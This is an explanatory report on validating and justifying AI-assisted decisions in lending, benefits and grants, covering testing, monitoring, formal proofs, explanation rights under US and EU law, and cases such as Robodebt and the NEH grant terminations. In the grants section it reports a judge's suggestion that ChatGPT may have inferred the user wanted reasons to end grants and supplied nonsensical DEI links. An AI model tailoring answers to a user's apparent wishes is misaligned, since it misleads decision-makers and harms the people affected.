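A bank that has fine-tuned a model on its own files will usually hold back some of them at random for testing, but Mukundan and colleagues warn that a random split can leave the same quirk in both the training and the test files. If one branch put a special cover sheet on its problem loans, the model could learn to recognise the sheet, pass the test and fail at every other branch.

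The supplier may have replaced the model by the time the outcomes arrive. When Vardi and Sedoc ran a later part of their study, two of the Llama models they had used were no longer available to them, so they had to substitute another. A bank can ask its supplier for notice of changes and for the right to keep an old version for a fixed period.

An organisation should also rerun its test files whenever the model changes and compare the verdicts file by file, since the total can stay the same when new errors replace old ones.

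### What monitoring catches, and how late

Monitoring can reveal some problems within hours. If a software fault cuts off part of the accounts, the number of files with missing figures will jump. If the bank reruns a fixed set of files every night, it will probably notice a significant change to the model the next morning. A shift in the recommendations takes a little longer to detect. If the model normally declines 20 files in 100 and one week declines 35, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. But the economy may have worsened, in which case the model may be right to decline more.

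A fall in accuracy can take years to show. Suppose the bank renews 100 credit lines a month on the model's advice, and 3% of them fail within 18 months. Each quarter's 300 renewals should then produce about nine failures. If the bank investigates whenever it finds 15 or more, it will have a false alarm about once every 25 quarters. If the failure rate doubles to 6%, the check on the first affected quarter has about an 80% chance of catching it. But that alarm would come 21 months after the change, by which time the bank will have renewed about 63 more bad credit lines than at the old rate. At a loss of £120,000 each, those extra failures would cost the bank over £7 million.

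The bank can get an earlier warning from signs such as a missed payment in the first six months, provided it has checked that they predict failure.

The bank may never detect wrong refusals, because a company it refuses has no repayment record there. If the model starts refusing too many companies, the failure rate among renewals will usually fall, and the monitoring reports will look better every quarter. Mukundan and colleagues therefore want institutions to monitor who the system excludes, how often staff override it, and whether its failures are concentrated in particular groups. They also want each institution to name a person with the authority to suspend the system's use.

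### Permission for one claim at a time

Good test results support only the claim that was tested. Mukundan and colleagues propose that regulators require institutions to justify each claim separately, in what they call a Validity Case, and allow institutions to rely on a system only to the extent that the evidence supports that claim.

Their example is an employer whose model predicts whether people will stay in a job for a year and has a good record on past employees. Managers describe a low score as a sign of poor diligence, and the employer proposes to reject low scorers automatically. The employer is now claiming that low scorers will probably leave, that they are not diligent, and that rejecting them will improve recruitment. The model's record supports only the claim about leaving, and only for people like those the employer has hired before.

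Better predictions would not establish the claim about diligence. Let *o* stand for everything the employer can observe, including who left, and *z* for diligence, which it cannot observe. Any account of how the two are related has the form

p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o),

where q(z | o) is the probability of a given level of diligence for someone with those records. A test against the records can check p(o), but it leaves q(z | o) open. People who leave early may lack diligence, or they may have had a bad manager. In the same way, late payments may be a sign of a careless finance department or of a large buyer that pays its own bills late.

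In the loan case, the bank would have to separate the claim that the customer has a 25% chance of default from the claim that declining is the best response. Halving the credit line or asking for security might be better, and testing the default predictions doesn't show which option is best.

An independent assessor could reach four findings under this proposal:

- The claim has no clear meaning, so the institution must reformulate or withdraw it.
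- The claim is clear but the evidence is too weak, so the institution must gather more, narrow the use or hold off.
- The evidence supports a limited use, so the institution may use the system for that and nothing else.
- The evidence contradicts the claim, so the institution must stop relying on it and reconsider past decisions.

A new model, a new group of customers or a new way of working would trigger a fresh assessment.

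Even a randomised trial showing that patients do better when their doctors use a diagnostic system would be evidence only for the system and the doctors together, since the doctors may have corrected its mistakes. Users can also make a system's results worse. Mukundan and colleagues cite a study of 1,298 people working through medical scenarios, in which those who used a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those who used their usual resources, although the models had done well when tested alone.

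The proposal is sensible, but nobody has tried it. It sets no universal standard of accuracy, so the findings would depend heavily on the assessor's judgement. Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that a completed form gives no assurance by itself, and that someone still needs to test whether different assessors would reach consistent findings.

### Grading advice that has no right answer

For some recommendations, no outcome will ever show whether they were right. If the bank turns the customer down, nobody will find out whether it would have repaid that £2 million. For such cases Vardi and Sedoc propose a "reliance certificate", which grades a recommendation by how well it survives changes to the question. The repetition and rewording described earlier are the first two of its four steps. In the loan case, the steps might look like this:

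| Step | What the bank asks the model | Grade if the verdict first reverses here |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | The same question about the same file, ten more times | No Warrant |
| Reword | "Decline or renew?" instead of "renew or decline?"; "Which would be the worse decision?" | No Warrant |
| Add plausible details | The customer has insured its invoices; it has signed a second large buyer | Conditional Warrant |
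| Shift the context | The credit line is £500,000; the lender is a different kind of bank | Basic Warrant |

A recommendation that never reverses gets the top grade, Strong Warrant. The whole procedure takes about 30 extra runs.

The model would seldom return "decline" in all ten repeats and after every rewording if its verdict were close. If it favours "decline" by 60 to 40, all ten repeats will return "decline" only 0.6% of the time, and even at 95 to 5 they will do so only 60% of the time.

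The bank then adds details. Insured invoices make no difference, but the second buyer changes the verdict to "renew", so the grade is Conditional Warrant. The officer now knows to check whether the customer has signed that contract. This is more useful than a confidence score, which wouldn't tell the officer what to check. If the verdict had reversed only for a £500,000 credit line, the advice on this file would have been no weaker, but it would have been a mistake for the bank to turn it into a general rule.

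The grade depends heavily on which details the bank tries. A full guarantee from a wealthy parent company would reverse almost any refusal, so a determined tester could probably reduce almost every "decline" to Conditional Warrant. Vardi and Sedoc say the details should be reasonable, but deliberately leave "reasonable" undefined. Another language model generated the details in their study. Vardi and Sedoc suggest that organisations could let decision-makers add their own, which would let the officer use local knowledge.

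The seven models in the study came from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family. Of GPT-5.6 Sol's 100 recommendations, 75 passed the repetition and rewording tests. Of these, 26 were graded Conditional Warrant, 13 Basic and 36 Strong. There were no right answers to check the grades against, so Vardi and Sedoc put the same 100 questions to 63 people, with about 21 answering each question. People tended to agree with one another more on questions where a model's recommendation had a higher grade. The correlation was between 0.37 and 0.59 for six of the models, but for Llama 3.1 8B it was so weak that it could have been due to chance.

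Agreement among people is an imperfect yardstick, though. People split almost evenly on whether an electric car or a train is more energy efficient per person, while both Claude models gave answers steady enough to earn the top grade. That steadiness may reflect either inflexibility or better knowledge of the subject.

Vardi and Sedoc also used 40 questions whose grades experts had set or checked in advance. On average, the six models in this test gave higher grades to the questions that the experts had graded higher, though the trend was not statistically significant for GPT-4.1 nano, the weakest model. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, exactly matched the experts' grade on 60% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 nano did so on 30%. Random guessing would have matched about 25%. The procedure therefore seems good enough to tell weak support from strong, but a bank shouldn't attach much importance to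 a difference of one grade.

Its main limit is that a stable recommendation can still be wrong. A model that recommends declining every small builder, whatever the details, would get the top grade for each of those refusals. Vardi and Sedoc suggest first testing a model on a diverse set of decisions to see whether nearly all of them get the same grade. That would expose a model whose recommendations rarely change on any subject, but could miss a bias against builders. They also say that the certificate alone should not determine whether to act. The same grade might be enough for a small overdraft that the bank can cancel next month, but not for ending a £2 million credit line.

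### What a proof covers

Testing always leaves some doubt because some cases remain untried. Formal verification can remove that doubt for one kind of claim, that a program meets a written specification. For example, a specification for a sorting program must require the output to be in order and to contain the same items as the input, because a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the first requirement. A proof that the program meets both requirements covers every possible list.

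The toy scoring formula is simple enough to verify by hand. Late payments have a positive weight, so one more late payment raises the predicted risk, whatever the other figures are. Suppose the bank also has a rule never to approve a company with four late payments. The formula cannot be proved to follow this rule, because there is a counterexample. A company with four late payments, debt equal to one year's earnings and interest covered eight times has a total of −1.7. This gives a risk of 15%, which is below the 20% limit, so the formula approves it.

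Proofs about real software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, finding bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines.

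Nobody has to read those lines, because a small program called a proof checker verifies every step. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates, since the checker will reject any invalid proof. This is probably the clearest case in which an organisation can rely on an AI's work without understanding how the AI produced it.

Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests these libraries by feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of the entry points for such tests, for inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Within those limits, the program will finish normally, without a crash or a memory error, which no feasible amount of testing could establish. However,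 the proofs don't show that the libraries are correct in every respect, since an image library could meet this specification and still display the wrong image.

A valid proof can also mislead if it starts from the wrong description. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) give convincing examples in *The proof is in the spec*, though they work for Runtime Verification, a formal-verification company, and so have an interest in showing that the work still needs experts. When researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how a program called Etcd keeps its copies of data consistent, it essentially reproduced the appendix of a well-known paper on the method. The description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Anthropic's proofs are less exposed to this problem because they concern the compiled code, which is what a computer runs.

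Another of their examples began with a deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct answer is 45, or 5 times 3². An AI tool translated the false statement into formal language but restricted x to whole numbers. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the formal version could be proved.

### Why a proof cannot settle the loan

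To prove "this loan should be declined", someone would first have to specify what makes declining right. "The company will default" is a claim about the future that nothing in the file logically implies. "The risk of default is above 20%" can follow from a formula such as the toy one, but only testing can show whether that formula predicts real defaults. "Bank policy requires the officer to decline" is provable if the policy consists of exact rules. But most credit policies also contain phrases such as "satisfactory management", which the bank could make exact only by deciding in advance what counts as satisfactory in every company.

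A proof about the language model itself would not settle the question either. Proving that changing the owner's name never changes the verdict would rule out one kind of unfairness, but the verdict could still be wrong.

Software can nevertheless check parts of the recommendation exactly:

| Part of the recommendation | Exact check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Interest cover is 4.0 | Redo the division | Whether the interest figure is the right one |
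| Page 31 contains a guarantee that expires in March | Find the quoted words on page 31 | Whether the guarantee covers this credit line |
| Interest cover is above the minimum in clause 14 | Compare 4.0 with 3.5 | Whether the software defines interest as clause 14 does |
| The risk of default is 25% | Recalculate the formula | Whether a quarter of such companies default |
| Decline | Check whether a fixed rule requires or forbids it | Whether declining is the best decision |

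Each check works only if somebody has set it up correctly. If a programmer had overlooked that clause 14 excludes the arrangement fee, their check would have confirmed the model's wrong figure of 3.2 every time.

Quotations are also easier to check than summaries. Mukundan and colleagues warn that a summary can turn a "possible drug reaction" into a "drug allergy", which changes the meaning even though the record does mention a reaction. They cite a study of 100 emergency department visits in which 42% of GPT-4's summaries contained invented information and 47% left out something clinically relevant, although the average potential harm was low. Newer models probably do better, but software that looks up quotations cannot detect what a summary has left out.

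The exact checks cost little to run, so the bank should automate them. Suppose five of the 12 errors in its test are wrong sums or misapplied clauses, and the new checks catch all five. That leaves seven errors in 400 files, or 1.75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 3.6%. This estimate is probably too low, because the bank designed the checks after studying those errors. It would need to test the checks on new files to find out how many other errors they catch.

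## Reasons owed to the people a decision affects

Even if the bank's tests and exact checks all go well, and the refusal is correct because the company would have defaulted, the bank may still owe the company reasons. A government department that refuses somebody a benefit even more clearly owes that person reasons.

### What people can do with reasons

Customers who know why a bank refused them can look for mistakes. If the bank has put another company's late payments on a business customer's file, that customer may be the only one who would notice, but it can't tell what to check from a letter that reads only "declined". Huang and Grote point out that the developer and the bank have to show that a model is reliable in general, while a customer who contests one decision has to find the error in it. Finding the error is the hardest of these tasks, and if the bank withholds its reasons, the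 customer has to do it with less information than the bank or the developer has.

Reasons are also useful when the decision contains no mistake. A company that learns that its dependence on one buyer counted against it can find other buyers. Huang and Grote cite the argument that people can plan their lives only if the institutions around them are regular and understandable enough.

Reasons matter even more when the decision-maker is a public body. Someone refused a loan can try another bank, but someone refused a state benefit cannot apply to another government. A benefits office has only the powers that the law gives it. Its power over claimants is legitimate, or held by right and not just by force, only while it stays within those limits. Stated reasons let claimants and courts check whether it has. If a department followed a machine that nobody could examine, then even if it paid every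 claimant what the law requires, nobody could tell, and nothing would protect claimants if somebody altered the machine.

An accurate prediction can also be a poor reason for what an institution does with it. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of a university that predicts students' marks from their test scores. Suppose, with invented figures, that each extra test point really does go with 0.4 more marks among students from equally good schools. Students with higher scores also tend to come from better schools. If each extra test point goes with 0.5 units of school quality, and each unit adds 0.3 marks, then anyone who predicts marks from test scores alone will find that an extra point is worth

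0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55 marks.

Predictions based on 0.55 are right on average. But a university that treats a low score as proof of a limited capacity to learn blames some students for their schools, and rejecting them withholds teaching that might have helped. Mukundan and colleagues argue that people whose opportunities depend on other people's histories need a real chance to challenge how the institution describes them. They should not have to prove the true level of a hidden trait to do so.

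### Causes and justifications

Someone who asks "Why did the bank refuse?" may be asking what caused the refusal or what justifies it. Causal reasons are the facts that led to the refusal, and justifying reasons are the facts that make it right under the bank's policy and the law. These can differ. For example, a manager might dismiss a worker who stole from the till, but do so because the worker had joined a union. The theft would have justified the dismissal, but the union membership caused it, which makes the dismissal unlawful in many countries.

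Shapley values, counterfactuals and reruns with a fact deleted are all ways of looking for causal reasons, while an officer who compares the customer's interest cover with clause 14 of the loan agreement is looking for a justifying reason. Because the causal reasons inside a language model are hard to find, officials might try to do without them. They would treat "decline" as a suggestion, work out for themselves whether declining is justified, and give the person affected that justification.

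This works well if a rule fixes the answer. In Britain, people with savings of more than £16,000 generally cannot claim Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. If a claimant has £20,000, the refusal is right whatever made the official look at the account. (If the software only ever points officials to people with foreign names, that is a separate wrong.)

It works less well when the official has discretion. Suppose 60 of the bank's company customers have weaknesses that would justify refusing renewal but don't require it. Half are in the north of the town and half in the south, and the two groups are equally risky. The model recommends refusing 18 of the northern companies (60%) and two of the southern ones (7%), because it has picked up a pattern in postcodes. An officer can write an honest and adequate justification for each of the 20 refusals by citing the company's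 weaknesses. But the other 40 companies have such weaknesses too, so the justifications cannot explain why the bank refused these 20.

An official's independent justification for a refusal is good enough only if the official would refuse every similar case on the same grounds. The organisation has to compare refusals with approvals to check this. The official must also really reconsider the case, which reviewers often fail to do once they have seen a recommendation.

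The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires US federal agencies to state briefly why they are refusing a written application. Courts judge an agency's decision on the grounds it gave at the time, not on justifications it offers later. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that it was not the real one. The Court demanded "genuine justifications for important decisions", a phrase that a federal judge quotes in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), a case about cancelled research grants.

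An official who reads the file, agrees with an AI recommendation and records why has probably met that standard. Approving the recommendation without reading it and then having a language model write the justification does not meet it, however good the text is.

### Justifying a plan to a commander

In the US Army's standard planning process, staff officers develop several courses of action, test them against the enemy's likely responses and recommend one to the commander, who decides. They give their reasons to a superior instead of the people affected, and one of the main uses of those reasons is to show when the plan should change. Suppose an AI system recommends crossing a river at the northern bridge because enemy artillery covers the southern one. Unless the staff officer can explain that reason, the commander won't know to reconsider the decision when the artillery moves.

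The officer can supply this justification independently, by checking where the guns are and how far they reach. Some decisions require it. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage, and a commander cannot make that comparison without knowing what the advantage is supposed to be. When a missile is seconds away, no one has time to explain, so the justification has to come beforehand, from tests of the defensive system and limits on its use.

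### The European right to an explanation

In the leading European case, an Austrian customer known in the court papers as CK could not get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found CK's finances too weak. When CK asked how the assessment worked, the agency gave information that suggested CK's credit standing was very good.

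The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions based solely on automated processing. On 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that this means an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". The court reasoned that people cannot properly use their right to contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it. Under the ruling, organisations must explain even complex systems, and a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, since few people could follow either.

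An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted CK to receive the formula, the value given to each factor and a year's worth of scores calculated under the same rule, so that CK could check the result. The EU court asked for less, suggesting that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the outcome. A company that claims trade secrets must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot rule out explanations in advance for all cases involving trade secrets.

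The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful to how the decision was made. A bank could not meet this requirement by passing on the three reasons a language model wrote, because it does not know whether those reasons produced the verdict. It can truthfully describe the procedure, including which documents and instructions the model received and what the officer did with the answer. It knows much less about the principles, but it can rerun the file without the late payments and report what changed, which is the kind of information the court suggested.

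That suggestion fits poorly with what the court itself says explanations are for. Huang and Grote argue that counterfactuals are poor at revealing errors, so someone could receive an explanation that satisfies the judgment and still be unable to tell whether the decision was wrong.

An organisation may still owe these duties when a person signs off the result. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the same court held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The GDPR protects only individuals, so the company in the loan case could not rely on it, although a sole trader could. Britain has its own version of the law, and its courts may consider the 2025 ruling but do not have to follow it.

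Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR in one respect, because it also covers decisions that people make with the help of an AI system. It applies to systems that the Act lists as high-risk, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness or eligibility for essential public benefits. Anyone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An explanation of those main elements comes closer to a justifying reason than anything in the GDPR.

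The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone the main rules for these systems to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's proposal for the delay covered the chapter that defines high-risk systems but not Article 86, which is in a later chapter. Lawyers could therefore argue either that the right already applies or that it has nothing to apply to until the definition takes effect, but an organisation that prepares its explanations now won't need to win that argument.

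### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must send consumers an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days, with the specific reasons or an offer to supply them. Larger businesses, such as the customer in the loan case, can ask for written reasons. A lender cannot satisfy the rule by saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

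The notices must give the reasons that actually affected the decision. The regulation's official commentary gives the example of a lender that has to disclose "age of automobile" even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The lender does not have to explain the connection. These notices therefore have to state what caused the decision but do not have to justify it, whereas a federal agency has to justify its decision with the reasons it actually relied on.

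The commentary suggests that a lender pick the main reasons from a scoring formula by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average either among applicants who only just passed or among all applicants. The toy formula gave this customer 0.8 points for each late payment, 0.5 for each unit of debt and −0.3 for each unit of interest cover, and more points mean more risk. Suppose companies that only just passed average one late payment, debt of 3.6 times earnings and interest covered four times, while the averages for all applicants are 1.5, 2 and 5.

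| Factor | Extra risk points compared with companies that only just passed | Extra risk points compared with all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Two late payments | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Debt of three times earnings | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Interest covered four times | 0 | +0.3 |

The late payments are the only reason for the refusal in one comparison, but in the other they come second to debt. Both notices would be true and follow the commentary, but they would lead the customer to fix different things.

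A language model does not assign points to each factor in an application. If the officer makes the decision, the notice must report what the officer actually considered. The bank has to find out what affected the model's recommendation if the officer only passes it on. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. The agency withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the regulation itself.

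### Secret scores in Houston

Houston's school district used scores from the software company SAS to help decide which teachers to dismiss. SAS calculated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results and treated its method as a trade secret. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge allowed the teachers to take their due process claim to trial. Due process is the fair procedure the Constitution requires before the government takes away something a person has a right to, such as a protected job. The judge reasoned that teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. Even their own expert could not reproduce the scores from the information available.

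Correcting an error would also have been difficult, because each score depended on the others. The district had told teachers that it would not rerun the analysis for one mistake, since that would change everybody else's results.

The judge did not find that the scores were inaccurate, and he rejected the teachers' claim that using them was irrational. A government may use a crude measure, but it cannot dismiss people based on one they have no way to check. The district settled later that year, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on such scores while they remained unverifiable. Because the case never reached a final judgment, its authority is limited. Its reasoning would apply at least as strongly to a language model, because SAS could have shown an independent expert how it calculated each score, but nobody can yet show how a language model arrived at a recommendation.

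### A rule that anyone could read

Automated government can go badly wrong even when everybody can follow the computation. From 2015 to 2019, Australia ran a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. Its central rule divided a person's annual income, taken from tax records, by 26, the number of fortnights in a year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The system spread the A$26,000 evenly over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and calculated that the person owed money.

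Robodebt calculated debts from people's average income over a year. This was unlawful because benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, which an annual average does not prove. Government lawyers had pointed out the problem in 2014, before the scheme began. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled against debts of this kind in several cases in 2017, but the government neither appealed nor stopped. By the time it conceded in 2019 that such a debt had no proper basis, it had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023, a Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

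Better tools for inspecting software would have changed nothing inside the government, because officials already knew the rule. The early letters did not explain the averaging clearly. A plain account would have helped the people who received the debts, because many could have seen at once that the average did not fit their year. But the department most needed somebody with the authority to ask for a justifying reason. That reason had to be a law that let the department treat an average as proof of income in a particular fortnight, and no such law existed.

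### A risk score that came without reasons

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents who had claimed childcare benefits, and in January 2021 the scandal brought down the government. Part of the problem was a computer model that gave applications a risk score, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that the officials received no information about why it had picked out a particular family.

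Inspection would have helped here, because anyone who read the list of inputs would have seen nationality on it, even without understanding how the model combined it with the rest. An official who knew that nationality had raised a family's score might also have opened the file with less suspicion.

But much of the harm came from a publicly known rule. Officials read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit if they could not document a small part of their childcare costs. A family that had received €10,000 and could not prove a payment of €300 might have to return all of it. People applied this rule, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it for years before changing its position in October 2019. A fully transparent model that did not use nationality would have spread the investigations more fairly, but the families it selected would still have faced the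 same rule.

### Grants that ChatGPT linked to DEI

In April 2025, the US government ended more than 1,400 humanities grants worth over $100 million. McMahon uses emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to describe how this happened. Two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit that President Trump had created that year, took over a review at the National Endowment for the Humanities, the agency that had awarded the grants. One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of projects that the agency's own staff had marked as unrelated to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). For each, Fox asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", and requested a yes or no with a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT understood it.

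ChatGPT said that a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes was related to DEI. It said the same of a plan to digitise old medical books with paper flaps, because this promoted inclusivity in digitisation. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred that Fox wanted reasons to end grants. That is possible, since hints about what a user wants do affect language models, but the words "at all" in the question may be enough to explain the answers, because most humanities projects relate in some way to a culture or group.

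Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, did not know that ChatGPT had produced the explanations, and later agreed in testimony that some of them made no sense. He had asked DOGE to spare projects whose explanation showed no link to DEI, but Fox and a colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, refused. DOGE staff then sent termination letters over McDonald's typed signature. The reason given in one version was that the agency was "repurposing its funding allocations" to further the President's agenda. That version mentioned neither ChatGPT nor DEI.

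The court needed the prompt, the spreadsheets and the decision-makers' names to find out what had happened, and nobody had to look inside a neural network. The government's first version of the official record had 27 documents and included none of this. After the judge ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more. The list of search terms was also informative. Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, an advocacy group's page on the case, notes that the staff searched for words such as "gay" and "BIPOC" (Black, Indigenous and people of color) but ran no similar searches for "heterosexual" or "white".

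If the agency's leaders had read the prompt in March 2025, they could have seen that it was far too broad. That might have saved the plastics book, but it would not have made the other terminations lawful. On 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. Even if ChatGPT had sorted every project correctly, DOGE would still have been ending grants because of their viewpoint and without authority.

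The National Endowment for the Humanities is now reinstating grants under the court's order. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Reinstated Awards* (2026) gave recipients until 30 November 2026 to respond. The government appealed on 6 July, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* still listed the case as ongoing in late August.

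### Whether legal explanations have become a formality

The people who lost their grants did receive reasons of a kind, which is why some critics expect little from a right to an explanation. Edwards and Veale's *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) warns of a "transparency fallacy", because most people have neither the time nor the expertise to use such a right. American credit notices support the critics' view, since the commentary to Regulation B allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant's was too short.

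One test of whether a letter is a formality is whether the sender could have sent it to somebody else. The grants letter fails this test because its template had a blank for little more than the application number. A letter to the bank's customer would pass if it gave the dates of the two late payments and the largest buyer's share of revenue, named the officer who decided, and disclosed that a computer system had recommended refusal. It could add that the bank would reconsider if the customer sent a signed contract with a second large buyer. The officer would first have to decide what the reasons were, but could then write the letter in ten minutes.

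Other writers hope that AI will make government easier to scrutinise. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that the duty to give reasons has helped make American agencies hard to follow. Changing one number in the limits on fine-particle pollution took three years and 700,000 public comments, and the explanation ran to 200 pages. Few judges or citizens can work through such a record, but a language model could help them find the assumptions behind the number. Caputo also wants outsiders to be able to tell who is responsible for a decision, which the typed signature on the grants letters concealed.

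The grants case supports this optimism in one respect. Because Fox used ChatGPT, a spreadsheet preserved the exact question and answers, and the grantees' lawyers could quote them in court. With the same version of the model, anybody could change a word in the prompt and see whether the answers changed. Fox had also sorted grants under headings such as "Craziest Grants". The spreadsheet recorded the search terms, but Fox admitted that the headings reflected Fox and Cavanaugh's subjective views, and the search terms cannot show why one grant struck them as crazier than another.

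But those records became public only because a judge insisted. Caputo would require agencies to keep a dossier on each AI system, with its purpose, test results and versions. A significant change to the model would count as a change to the rule it applies and would require a new public procedure. Courts would defer more readily to agencies that had audited their systems properly. This would improve on the 27 documents, but an audit of a whole system may not explain to a claimant why their claim was refused.

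AI also makes reasons much easier to write. In an afternoon, an agency could produce a 200-page defence of almost any number. Its critics would need AI to read it, and would then have to check what that AI had left out. Caputo accepts that making decisions understandable is only a precondition of accountability. Australian officials, for example, understood Robodebt's averaging rule for years before anyone with the power to stop it did so.

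## What supervisors of banks and medical software ask for

Bank supervisors and medical software regulators, like customers and claimants, can ask an organisation to justify its use of a model. The supervisors worry that a bad model could lose a bank a great deal of money, and the regulators worry about harm to patients. Both have long dealt with products whose workings the supplier kept secret, so their rules show what they will accept in place of an explanation.

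### The American banking guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the three federal agencies that supervise American banks replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The agencies are the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Bankers refer to the new *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) by its Federal Reserve number, SR 26-2, or as OCC Bulletin 2026-13. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

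The guidance applies to methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. It would apply to the toy scoring formula if the bank had fitted the weights to past defaults, but not to a program that only compares interest cover with the minimum in clause 14.

Under the guidance, model validation has three parts. The first is a review of conceptual soundness, in which the bank examines the model's design, assumptions and data. For example, a validator could ask why the toy formula has no term for dependence on a single buyer. The second, outcomes analysis, compares the model's outputs with what happened later. The third, ongoing monitoring, checks whether the model still works as customers and markets change.

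The agencies accept that nobody can question the design of several hundred decision trees branch by branch. They write that evaluating the theory behind a model may be important in some cases, but that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical in others. They don't name any interpretability measures, so a bank could offer its examiners a chart of SHAP values, which can be a poor guide to how a complex model behaves.

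Benchmarking is more promising. Suppose the bank runs a supplier's opaque model and its own readable scorecard on 5,000 past loans to small businesses, and the two disagree on 300 of them. The supplier's model is right on 190 of the 300 and the scorecard on 110. However, 60 of the 300 borrowers are builders, and the supplier's model is right on only 15 of those. If the bank used the scorecard for builders and the supplier's model for everyone else, it would get 80 of the 300 wrong, compared with 110 with the supplier's model alone. It should confirm this on other loans, since it found the pattern in these. The bank could learn all this without seeing the supplier's code. But benchmarking can't detect errors on the 4,700 loans where the two models agree, since both may be wrong, so the bank still needs outcomes analysis.

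### Effective challenge

The agencies also want banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the organisation to have them fixed.

Many reviewers lack expertise, influence or independence. The government lawyers who pointed out the flaw in Robodebt in 2014 had the expertise but evidently not the influence. The loan officer can overrule one refusal but can't change the model. A manager whose bonus depends on launching the model by June has influence but isn't independent.

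When a supplier owns the model, nobody at the bank can change its weights. Challenge can then be effective only if the challengers have the power to limit what the bank uses the model for, or to make the bank stop using it.

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies acknowledge that suppliers may withhold code, data or methodology, but say the same principles apply. They say the bank or an outside party should validate the product, and the bank should understand its design, development data and performance. The agencies don't explain how a bank can understand a design that the supplier keeps secret. In practice, a bank has to depend more on the product's results when it can find out less about the design.

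### What the April guidance leaves out

Banks do not have to follow this guidance. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although they add in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore could not criticise the bank merely for failing to benchmark its model, but could intervene if an unchecked model led to reckless lending.

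Another footnote excludes generative AI, including the language model in the loan case, and agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions such as making payments. The agencies call these "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to choose suitable controls under its own risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of such systems and withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

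Oddly, the exclusion means the guidance stops applying if the bank replaces a readable formula for scoring customers with a language model that nobody can follow.

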